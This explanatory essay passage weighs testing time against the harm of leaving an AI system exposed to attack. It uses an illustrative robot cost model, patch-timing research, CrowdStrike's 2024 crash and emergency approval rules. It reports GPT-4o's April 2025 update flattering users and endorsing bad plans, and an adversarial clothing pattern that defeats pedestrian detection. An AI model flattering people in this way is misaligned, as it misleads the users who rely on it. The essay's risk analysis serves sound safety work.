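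The evidence supports the objection that the scope of a change to a neural network is a poor guide to its effects. The networks that Yan and colleagues compared had the same design and training data but differed on a tenth of the pictures. Cacioli classed the Llama update as minor and the Qwen update as a new generation, yet performance reliably changed on 21% of the questions after the first and 28% after the second. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) itself reports that performance can change significantly with every update, and calls for regression testing after retraining.

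The rule works well for filters and software patches, whose effects engineers can trace. For new weights, the firm should measure the update's scope by how much the model's behaviour changes. It can run its stored pictures through the old and new models and count the encounters in which only one detects the pedestrian. Suppose the old model missed 12 people in 240,000 encounters and the two models differ on 9. The new model then missed at most 21 people in those encounters, or about 1 in 11,400. If the models differ on 2,000, the firm should treat the update as a new model, even if it added few training examples.

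A replay covers only the situations in the stored pictures, and it cannot show what happens when a robot reacts differently and then sees a different scene. The operational test is therefore worth keeping even when the replay finds few differences. The National Academies also advise the Air Force to plan for the required data, retraining and extra testing in its procedures for urgent updates. The robot firm should likewise choose its emergency tests in advance.

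### A minimum test set for the robot fix

With five test tracks, the firm could run the following tests in about ten hours. It can leave out tests of the parcel lock and the battery, which the new weights do not affect.

- Replay the stored pictures through both models. This is the quickest way to find regressions that the average would not reveal, and engineers can look at each one.
- Make the 600 random walks in the new pattern that the threshold for wearers requires. The update exists to detect these people.
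- Try every attack that the firm has repaired before, in fresh variants as well as the stored form. Retraining can undo an old repair, and engineers may have trained the model on the stored cases.
- Send past people in striped, checked and brightly printed clothes. A model that stops for all of them would pass every attack test and still be useless for deliveries.
- Run 2,000 new simulated encounters, weighted towards children, wheelchair users and rain after dark. A miss is most likely or most harmful in these cases, and the engineers have not trained on them.
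- Make 300 stops with the laser brake in the conditions where the new model misses people. The old 1% figure may not apply there.
- Run 20 robots on real streets for four hours, each with an attendant who can stop it. This is the short operational test. It checks the version that the firm will actually install, including its timing and settings, which tests of the model alone would not cover.

Even if the new model missed no one in the 2,000 simulated encounters, and these were a fair sample of encounters with ordinary pedestrians, the result would support only the claim that it misses at most about 1 in 670 without earlier evidence. To claim 1 in 10,000, the firm would still need the longer tests or good reason to believe that the new model is no worse than the old one.

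## When does waiting cost more than releasing an under-tested fix?

After its ten-hour test set, the robot firm would need about nine more days to finish the full programme. Whether the remaining tests are worth the longer exposure depends on how much harm the attack does each day and how likely the tests are to find a serious problem.

### A simple cost model

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The clock starts when the retrained model is ready, and four quantities matter:

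- a is the harm the attack does on each day that the old model stays in service.
- r is the chance that the new model, before any testing, has a serious new fault.
- k is the speed at which testing finds such a fault. After t days of tests, the chance that one remains is r·e^(−kt).
- L is the harm a serious fault does if the firm releases the model with the fault in it.

If the firm tests for t days and then releases, the expected cost is

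C(t) = a·t + r·e^(−kt)·L.

The attack adds the same amount every day, while each day of testing removes less than the day before. The firm should keep testing until another day would remove less expected harm than the attack adds. That happens at

t = (1/k)·ln(k·r·L/a),

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number.

For the robots, let one unit of harm be 10 missed pedestrians. The old model misses 20 wearers a day, so a = 2. Suppose r = 0.2 and L = 100, where L equals 1,000 extra misses. Running a model ten times worse than the limit on the whole fleet for five and a half days would cause about that many. With k = 0.5, each day of testing has a 39% chance of finding a fault that is still there.

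| Days of testing | Harm from the attack | Expected harm from a new fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 12.1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 11.4 |
| 3.2 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 1.6 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 0.1 | 20.1 |

Releasing the fix immediately costs almost the same as finishing the test programme first, and both cost nearly twice as much as releasing after 3.2 days. Any release between day 2 and day 5 costs at most 12% more than the best one, so the firm can work with rough estimates.

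Different conditions can change the answer completely:

- If five times as many people wear the pattern, the attack costs 10 a day. The first day of testing would then remove less harm than the attack adds, so the firm should release at once, at a cost of 20.
- If r is only 0.02, as it might be for a narrow filter, the firm should also release at once, at a cost of 2.
- If parking the robots ends the attack and costs 0.5 a day, the firm should park them and test for 6 days. The total is 4.0.

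### What a staged rollout changes

A staged rollout lowers L, because a fault that reaches only 20 of the 1,000 robots does at most 2 units of harm instead of 100. But the other 980 robots keep the old model. If the firm updates 20 robots immediately and watches them for two days, the rest of the fleet misses about 39 wearers, which adds 3.9 units of harm. Including 0.4 for the chance of a fault on the 20 robots, the total is 4.3, much less than 10.4.

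That figure assumes that two days on 20 robots will expose any serious fault. If they expose only half of the serious faults, the total rises to 14.1, and the firm would do better to test for 3.2 days and then update every robot at once. Staging without prior tests is better only if it exposes at least about seven in ten serious faults. The firm could also run two days of simulation while the 20 robots are on the street. If the two methods find different faults, the total is about 8.0 even when the street trial exposes only half.

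Staging loses its advantage under a heavier attack. When the attack causes a loss of 10 units a day, two days of staging result in a loss of 19.6 units from missed wearers alone, about the same as releasing to the whole fleet at once.

The firm can also lower L by noticing faults sooner. If it caught the tenfold rise in misses after one day on the full fleet, the fault would cause a loss of 18 units. The first day of testing would then add more loss through delay than it prevented, so the firm should release at once, with an expected loss of 3.6 units. A good miss counter, installed before the attack, can therefore save more than three days of testing.

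### What the model leaves out

Some serious faults are missed by every test and found only later. Suppose the firm's tests could never find a quarter of the serious faults. The lowest total rises from 10.4 to 14.3, but the best testing time falls to 2.6 days because each day of testing finds fewer of them. A firm that distrusts its tests should put the effort into monitoring instead of running the same tests for longer.

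A fix may also work only partly. If the new model detects half of the people wearing the pattern, each day of delay causes 1 unit of harm instead of 2, and the best time to release it is later, at 4.6 days. Partial fixes are common in ordinary software. *Talos* (2017), a study of quick workarounds for security flaws, found that nine of the vulnerabilities it examined took between two and six attempts to patch correctly.

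The harm also changes over time because attackers react. If the number of people wearing the pattern doubled every day, the firm should release after 1.3 days. Attackers may also react to the firm's policy. In *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2026) simulated a game in which defenders commit to a rule for choosing what to patch first, and an attacker sees the rule before deciding which exploits are worth developing. They scored each rule both against the attacks recorded under the old policy and against an attacker who responds to the rule.

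At one intermediate cost of developing an exploit, patching known exploited flaws first was better against the recorded attacks, by 3.0% of the losses under the old policy. Against the responding attacker, patching in order of a severity score published with each flaw was better by 4.7%. The two evaluations agreed at a lower and a higher cost. The costs are synthetic, so the result does not show how often such reversals happen, but it is a reason to be careful when estimating a from past attacks. If the firm announces that it always tests for three days, attackers may time their next pattern for the busiest three days of the year.

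Finally, the model adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. Pedestrians bear the risk from the attack and the faults, while the firm and its customers bear the cost of parking. At HSE's values, a missed pedestrian costs about £32 on average, because so few misses end in an injury. Parking at 0.5 a day therefore values 20,000 lost deliveries at £160, or less than a penny each. If the firm entered its real losses, the calculation would favour keeping the robots running. But cost-benefit analysis cannot justify a risk above HSE's upper limit, which wearers of the pattern soon reach. The firm should check the limits on individual risk first and use the model only to choose among the options that remain.

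### When to install a security patch

System administrators have faced a similar choice for decades. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) compared the expected cost of a bad patch, which falls as other users try the patch and report problems, with the expected cost of a break-in, which rises as attack tools spread. They advised patching when the two costs are equal.

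Total cost is not necessarily lowest where the curves cross. In the robot example, they cross at 2.7 days, and releasing then costs 10.6 instead of the minimum of 10.4, so the error hardly matters. If the attack costs 10 a day, though, the curves cross after 1.1 days, when releasing the fix immediately would have cost less.

Beattie and colleagues' data are more useful than the rule. They examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public vulnerability database and found patches for 112. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. Half of the 20 problems were discovered within 17.5 days, but the average was 64 days and the longest was 500. The number of newly reported problems levelled off at about 10 days and again at about 30, so the researchers suggested applying patches at one of those two times when administrators could not estimate their own risk of a break-in.

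The 18% is close to the invented r of 0.2, although patches that were revised were not necessarily disastrous. One of the 20 did no harm for four months, until it clashed with a later update. But k is much lower than assumed. Judging by the median, it is only about 0.04 a day for someone who waits for other people to find the faults. With L at 100, waiting is then better only if the attack does less than about 0.7 units of harm a day. A ten-day delay would be right if a day of exposure did about 1/210 as much harm as a bad patch, and a thirty-day delay if it did about 1/460. Those ratios may fit an obscure server but are unlikely to fit a system already under attack.

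Waiting also helps only if someone else installs the fix first. Beattie and colleagues note in a footnote that their advice would be much less effective if everyone followed it. A firm that retrains its own model has no other users to wait for. Beattie and colleagues also left out switching a service off, arguing that anyone who can do without the service probably should not be running it. The delivery robots are a fair counterexample, since a firm can do without deliveries for six days and still want them for the rest of the year.

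Later evidence supports updating quickly, but mainly for organisations that can do so within days. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2023) studied campaigns by well-resourced hacking groups. Compared with an organisation that updated on the day of release, one that waited a month had 4.9 times the odds of a break-in, and one that waited three months had 9.1 times the odds. If attacked, even the fastest updater would have suffered a break-in 14% to 33% of the time.

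Most organisations need time for regression tests. When Di Tizio and colleagues allowed for that time, they found that an organisation could skip 88% of updates, installing only those that fixed publicly known flaws, without significantly changing its odds of being compromised. *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (2023), a shorter account of the work, uses a one-month delay for testing. Most of the benefit of updating quickly is gone after a month, so it makes sense to test a few important updates quickly rather than all of them slowly.

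### How official deadlines have shortened

Administrators used to have one strong reason to delay a patch. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023), a study of system administrators, explains that a patch is most likely to cause trouble on the day of its release, when few if any attackers are exploiting the flaw. An administrator could therefore let others find the problems while the risk of attack was low.

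That quiet period has largely disappeared for the flaws attackers exploit. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 2018 exploitation began an average of 63 days after the patch. By 2024, it began an average of one day before the patch. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that the average for 2025 was seven days before the patch. This average covers only flaws that were exploited, and attackers never exploit most of the others.

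AI may shorten the time further by making exploits cheaper. Jiang and colleagues cite an OpenAI test in which an automated audit of the Linux kernel produced working exploits for an average of $1,279 each, including the cost of finding the flaw.

Governments have responded with much tighter deadlines. According to the software company Automox, earlier US rules gave federal agencies 15 days to patch flaws in systems reachable from the internet, and about two weeks to patch any flaw on the official list of flaws known to be exploited. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) replaced both rules on 10 June 2026. One reason it gave was the shrinking time between patch and attack, and AI's possible role in it (CISA, 2026).

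CISA's new directive ranks flaws by four criteria: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Agencies must follow the new timelines from 7 December 2026.

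India's guidance is stricter still, though its timelines are indicative. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in an organisation's most important internet-facing systems, CERT-In (2026), the national computer emergency team, expects the organisation to patch, mitigate or remove the exposure within 12 hours where feasible. It allows one day for other critical flaws that outsiders can reach, and three to five days for most of the rest. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had earlier suggested five days for internet-facing services and a week for operating systems and applications, according to The Stack.

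Probably few organisations can meet such deadlines. Verizon figures quoted by CyberScoop show that in 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median full repair took 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run that list at CISA, said he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline.

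The NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) also tells organisations to expect a surge in patches as AI helps people exploit old weaknesses at scale. If the same testers have to divide their days among more updates, the model's k falls for each one. Schmidt and colleagues cite a Defense Science Board study that found a widening gap between fielding and testing in the US military.

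The four US criteria all concern the attack, not how likely the patch is to break something, so the deadlines depend on a but not on r or L. That is reasonable for a typical software patch, but less so for a retrained vision model, which could reach a three-day deadline with most of its tests still to be run.

The rules do allow restriction. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, does not require a provider to repair a flaw fully once the provider has reduced it so that attackers can no longer automate its use or reach it over the internet. An Australian government alert of 17 November 2026, *Vulnerabilities are moving quickly, so patch, protect, prevent*, warns that attackers have exploited some flaws within 48 hours of a patch or advice appearing. It tells organisations that cannot update at once to restrict exposure until they can. This matches the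 result for the parked robots, where a restriction that caused little loss left time for six days of tests.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The best-known failure of a fast security update came from CrowdStrike, a US company whose Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. The faulty part was a set of matching rules, not a learned model, but the company faced the same choice between speed and testing.

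Falcon's Windows program runs deep inside the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike tested new versions of the program extensively, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Several times a day, it also sent out "rapid response content", which told the existing program what to look for. This content went to every customer's machines, including those running older versions. The company treated it as data instead of code and relied on an automatic validator to check each file.

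CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis of August 2024 traces the fault to a feature the company added that February to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the first rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. The feature passed a stress test in March, and four sets of rules that used it worked normally in March and April.

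On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more sets, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The validator assumed that the program would supply all 21 values, as the definition said, and approved the file. The company relied on the March test, the validator and the four earlier successes, and did not run the file in the real program before releasing it. On customers' machines, the program tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

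The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, fewer than 1% of those in use but enough to ground flights and disrupt hospitals and banks. Many crashed every time they started and could not download the correction, so staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon to come back online.

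A quick rollback limits L only if the broken system can still receive it. The robot firm should check, for example, that a robot can load the old model even when the new one crashes at startup.

Staging would have required only a short delay here, since a crash is about the easiest fault to notice. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of machines and waited an hour, the file might have crashed 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. To judge whether every file should be delayed by an hour, suppose one in 1,000 causes a crash on this scale. Each file then crashes an average of 8,500 machines without staging and 85 with it. The delay is worthwhile unless attackers can use that hour to do as much harm as about 8,400 crashes. Most of the threats that such files address don't spread that fast, though a few attacks do.

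CrowdStrike has since corrected the validator and made the program check the length of the list before reading from it. It now tests new content in the real program, releases it in stages, and gives customers more control over when they receive it. It also hired two outside firms to review its code and its release process. These changes add little delay, which suggests that the earlier process saved very little time in return for the risk.

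### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, though no attacker was involved. The release finished on 25 April 2025. Users soon found that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, even endorsing bad plans and feeding anger or doubt. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version the next day, and the process took about 24 hours.

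In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had passed its standard evaluations and that a small group of users who tried it alongside the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

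No evaluation measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. The trial with users was a poor safeguard because people often like being flattered. For this fault, k was close to zero, so OpenAI would have learned nothing about it by running the same evaluations for another month.

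No attack was under way, so waiting would only have briefly delayed any improvements in the update. The testers' unease was a good reason to wait and find out what felt wrong. During an attack, OpenAI would find it harder to act on the same unease, but it could still ask the testers for an example and check it within the hour. OpenAI said it would in future treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when it could not measure them precisely, and would give more weight to testers who interact with a model.

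### Which quantity matters most

The table shows how the best result for the robots changes when the firm improves one quantity by a factor of two.

| Change | Best testing time, in days | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 10.4 |
| The attack does half as much harm per day | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Tests find faults twice as fast | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| A serious fault is half as likely, or does half the harm | 1.8 | 7.7 |

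The daily harm from the attack, a, matters most once an attack has begun. It varies far more than the other quantities. It is 2 units a day if 1 pedestrian in 10,000 wears the pattern, and 200 if 1 in 100 does. The firm can also change it fastest, by slowing or parking the robots within the hour. The firm can speed up its tests and limit the damage from a bad update too, but mostly by preparing beforehand.

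The firm should first count the wearers its robots meet, if necessary by posting a few people on the busiest streets. It should then see how cheaply it can reduce the harm. It needs good values for r and k only after those two steps.

The firm can estimate both from its own past updates. For each update, it records whether a serious fault was ever found, how many days of testing it took to find, and whether the tests or the public found it. If the firm has put 40 updates through the ten-day programme and 8 had a serious fault, r is 8/40, or 0.2.

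Suppose the tests found seven of the faults, after 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 2 and 3 days, and the eighth got through all ten days and turned up on the street. To estimate k, the firm divides the number of faults that the tests found by the total time that faults were exposed to testing:

k = 7 / (8 + 10) = 0.39 a day.

With the other values unchanged, the best testing time is 3.5 days. If the firm left out the escaped fault when calculating k, it would get 0.88 and release after 2.5 days, because its tests would look better than they are.

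Forty updates give only a rough estimate of r. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 36%, and over that range the best time varies from 1.4 to 5 days. The firm also has to wait before it counts an update as clean, because faults can take weeks to surface, as they did in many of the security patches.

Emergency updates need a separate record, since engineers in a hurry probably make more mistakes. A firm that has made only two or three emergency updates could start from its value of r for routine updates and assume a higher one. It can estimate k sooner by deliberately training, say, ten models with known defects, for instance by leaving wheelchair users out of the training data, and measuring how long the emergency tests take to catch each defect. The estimate will be somewhat optimistic, because engineers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

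The same log should record how long each step of a release took. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations that are slow to adopt new defences measure how long they take to deploy a patch before trying to shorten that time, and then ask which safeguards are critical and which survive through "bureaucratic inertia". If one of the robot firm's tests has never found a fault in 40 updates, the firm could consider dropping it from the emergency set, unless the fault it checks for could kill someone. Waiting a day for a signature adds a day of attack harm without finding any faults.

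## Who may accept the risk when time is short?

A signature establishes who judged the evidence and who answers for the result, though collecting it finds no faults. At the robot firm, the fleet manager knows the harm delay can cause, because her staff take the calls when a robot bumps into somebody, but she cannot judge whether the retrained model has new faults. The engineers can, but they may understate the risk without meaning to, because they built the fix and colleagues ask them every day why it isn't out yet. Pedestrians get hurt if either the manager or the engineers are wrong, but they have no part in the sign-off.

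Emergency rules differ on who signs, what that person may skip, what must follow and by when.

### A higher risk needs a more senior signature

Under MIL-STD-882E, the military safety standard with the severity matrix, the level of a risk determines who may accept it. A programme manager may accept a Medium or Low risk, but a Serious risk must go to a programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and a High risk to the service's top acquisition official. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must agree first.

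Managers who dislike asking their superiors for permission have a reason to reduce the risk instead. But the system has a gap that matters under attack, because a large rise in risk may not require a more senior signature. In the earlier example, the robots' chance of killing somebody rose ninefold, but the rating stayed at Serious.

The robots' users are the firm's customers, who mostly care about getting their parcels. A city official who licenses the fleet would better represent pedestrians. The firm should also name deputies, since an attack may start outside working hours.

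### The waiver for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons, such as operator-supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles.

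A modified weapon needs a new review if it differs so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Relevant differences include changes in its algorithms and in the countermeasures an enemy is likely to use. A weapon repaired in response to a new kind of attack could therefore need a new review.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in these reviews may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive them. The waiver clause covers the review and does not mention the directive's separate section on testing, which requires tests of later changes to check that critical safety features still work. The duty to run those tests therefore remains, but a waiver removes the review in which senior officials verify that the testing was adequate. The clause sets no expiry date.

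Human Rights Watch (2023) lists the waiver as one of the directive's significant loopholes. Defenders of the waiver could argue that a commander under attack may not have time to get three signatures. Public evidence does not show how often officials use the waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon met the criteria for review or that any that did had received waivers. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews of particular weapons, the Pentagon declined to comment.

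Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. The requirement is in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, and the notice must give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. An expected duration is weaker than an expiry date because the waiver doesn't lapse when the time is up. The public may also never see the notice.

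These details come from the 2023 version of the directive and may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the defence secretary how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version compressed testing.

### Medical devices: approval before the emergency

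The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company get some changes approved before it needs them. In guidance issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA describes a "predetermined change control plan" for devices that use AI, which the company submits with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release a listed change without a new application if the new version passes the tests in the plan. If the new version fails, the company records the failure and does not release that version.

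The decision about how much evidence is enough is then made before an attack, without time pressure and with a regulator involved. The drawback is that the FDA expects the listed changes to be specific. "Retrain the same network on more pictures from these scanners" could qualify, but "respond to any future attack" would be too vague.

Under FDA guidance from 2017, a company usually needs no new application for a software change made solely to strengthen security, provided the change has no other effect on the device. The company must still validate the patch. If a vulnerability poses an unacceptable risk to patients, the company has an incentive to act quickly. Under guidance from 2016, it can avoid a formal report to the FDA if it knows of no deaths or serious injuries, tells customers within 30 days, distributes a validated fix within 60 days and belongs to a group that shares information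 about threats.

### The robot fix on day one

Suppose delivery robots came under the same rules as medical devices, and the firm had an authorised plan for retraining its vision model on newly discovered patterns. Under the plan, a new model must pass the ten-hour minimum test set before 20 robots can use it unattended. The whole fleet can use it once it has completed 30,000 fresh simulated encounters without a miss.

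- At hour 0, the firm can park the robots or slow them to a crawl. It needs nobody's permission to stop using its own machines.
- At hour 6, the retrained model is ready, but the plan does not yet allow its release.
- At hour 16, if the model has passed the minimum set, it goes onto 20 robots. The other 980 stay in the crawling mode.
- At about hour 38, on the second day, the simulation ends and the firm can update the fleet.

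The last condition would reject many good models. The firm could avoid that with a longer test that allows a few misses, but it would have to write that test into the plan before the attack.

Without a plan, the firm would probably need a new application, because retraining could significantly affect safety. The FDA aims to decide on the usual kind of application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the firm's answers. The firm couldn't use the security route for the retrained model, since any of the model's outputs may have changed. It probably could use that route to repair the software library that let the intruder in, and might install the repair on the first day. The same attack can therefore mean a wait of hours or months, depending mostly on what the firm wrote down beforehand.

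### Modified systems in the EU

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea. The maker of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, and repeat it after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects the system's compliance and the maker did not plan for it in the first assessment. A maker that described emergency retraining in the first assessment therefore has a much better chance of avoiding a second one.

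It is less clear how the test treats an unforeseen repair. Retraining a model may restore the resistance to attack that the Act requires but reduce the accuracy it also requires. For most stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list, the company does the assessment itself, so even repeating it need not take long. That helps in an emergency, but it leaves the judgement with the people who built the fix.

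The Act also has an emergency exception. A national authority may allow a high-risk system into use before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health, but only for a limited period while the assessment continues. Police and civil protection authorities facing an imminent threat to life may start using a system before requesting permission. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard the system's outputs. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

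These high-risk rules do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved their start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

For the most capable general-purpose models, companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report when something materially undermines that justification, as a serious new jailbreak might. If the company's own change undermines it, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Retraining that gives the model new abilities could trigger this duty, but a filter that only blocks more attacks probably would not. At a model's first release, a company acting in good faith may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

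| Rule | Who signs | What they may skip | What must follow | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Manager or official whose rank matches the risk | Further risk reduction | Tracking of the accepted risk | No fixed end |
| Directive 3000.09 waiver | Deputy defence secretary | Senior review | Notice to Congress | 30 days |
| FDA change plan | Company, under a plan the FDA has authorised | New application | The plan's tests | Before release |
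| FDA route for serious vulnerabilities | Company | Formal report to the FDA | Notice to customers, then a validated fix | 30 and 60 days |
| EU AI Act emergency exception | National authority | Finishing the assessment before use | The rest of the assessment | Within the authorised period |
| EU code, first release | Company | Full report at launch | Full report | 15 business days |

Of these, only the FDA plan sets the tests before the emergency and requires them before release. It seems the best model for an attack that a firm can partly foresee. For a completely new attack, the firm needs an exception, in which case the last two columns matter most.

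### The dispute over independent testers

In the US military, the argument is mainly about who should check the system. An independent tester works for neither the builder nor the programme office that buys the system. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees independent testing across the armed services.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut that office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He wrote in a memorandum that a review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The services have their own test agencies, so supporters of the cut could see a second layer of oversight as mostly a source of delay.

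Later policy makes a broader case for speed. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk than fielding imperfectly aligned AI. The strategy also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum also calls for faster adoption, but adds that fielded systems must be robust, steerable and controllable.

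Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, gives the strongest practical reason for haste. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he warns that unless a system gets regular updates, an adversary will corrupt it until it is "worse than not having AI in the first place". He expects updates within hours or days and doubts that each one can go back to a central test facility in wartime. He suggests training people in combat units to test AI on the spot.

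Shanahan also warns that competition with China could lead the Pentagon to cut testing short. Schmidt and colleagues share that worry and report that programme offices and contractors sometimes accept a higher risk of failure in battle to lower the risk to their budget or schedule. They also object to the timing of the cut, because the automated tools meant to replace human testers are still close to prototypes. Guertin, one of the three, used to run the test office, so he knows its work well and has a stake in its reputation.

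The history of the F-35 fighter shows what late testing can cost. A simulator needed to test the aircraft in simulated combat became operational only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 of them. The delayed tests found faults that could be corrected, but fixing them earlier would have been less expensive. The military had 1,000 aircraft in the meantime, which supporters of speed could count as a benefit. Early delivery is a weaker argument for an AI system under attack, because an undiscovered fault may give the enemy a second way in.

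Schmidt and colleagues add that poor testing can slow a system's adoption, since troops hesitate to rely on equipment that nobody has properly tested. Josh Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) describes a related problem with an AI pilot that had beaten a human in simulated dogfights. In a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off because of the same novel manoeuvres that had impressed its developers. But Wallin also worries that too much process will slow the Pentagon down, and says an AI system for personnel records should not face the same tests as a weapon.

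The case for independent testing of weapons is strong, but it does not require a central office to approve every update. Shanahan's testers in combat units would be fast enough. They should report to the test office, because they would not be independent if the commander who wants the update also decided their promotions. Testers also tend to be too cautious, since they get blamed for faults they miss but rarely for delays. It therefore seems better for them to estimate the risk of the fix, and for someone who also answers for harm from the attack to decide whether to accept that risk.

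### A draft that asks for lighter tests and for caution

*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* is a set of 22 recommendations on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It is not government policy. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), American, Indian, European and Chinese experts wrote the recommendations during nearly two years of unofficial talks. INHR, a Geneva-based organisation, publishes the full paper.

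Under the draft, tests of an update may differ in depth and breadth from those done before a system's first use. The draft also recommends that test plans specify the conditions for updating a model in the field and what combat units may do. Finally, it recommends that states follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience, using "caution, pause, and review" when they introduce a product whose effects are unknown or disputed.

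The two recommendations are easy to reconcile in peacetime, when a state can pause a new system and run lighter tests on small updates to an old one. Under attack, precaution is a better reason to restrict the system than to delay the fix. But a state cannot safely restrict a missile defence system during a raid, and the draft does not explain how to choose in that case.

### Whether exceptions become routine

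Critics of emergency rules fear that people who have skipped a test once will skip it again. US drug regulation has long experience with postponed tests. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, on condition that the company completes a confirmatory trial after the drug goes on sale. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those 104 had passed their planned completion dates. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, went on sale in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but it stayed on the market until 2023.

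The record shows that conditions are weak when a company can keep selling without meeting them. It doesn't show that they are worthless, because most of the companies finished or were still on schedule. Late in 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and a faster way to withdraw a drug.

An exception can also do harm before it becomes routine. In March 2020 the FDA allowed companies to sell COVID-19 antibody tests they had validated themselves. Many turned out to be unreliable, and in May the FDA gave companies ten business days to apply for emergency authorisation. Shuren and Stenzel, two FDA officials, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that with hindsight they would not have allowed sales without a review. A time limit would have done little about the unreliable tests sold in the first seven weeks. The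 robot firm therefore needs its minimum test set as well as a deadline for the remaining tests.

The earlier cost model shows roughly how much the deadline reduces risk. Ten hours of testing lower the chance of a serious fault from 20% to about 16%. If the firm then finishes the ten-day programme while the model is in service, the chance that a fault remains falls to about 1 in 740. If it never finishes the programme and makes six emergency updates a year, it can expect to leave about one serious fault in service every year.

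An expiry date on permission to use the new model makes the firm finish its tests, provided the firm could accept what happens at expiry. If the permission lapses after 14 days and the robots have to go back to the old, vulnerable model, managers will extend the permission. If the robots switch to the crawling mode instead, pedestrians are safe and the firm loses most of its deliveries, which gives it a good reason to complete the tests on time.

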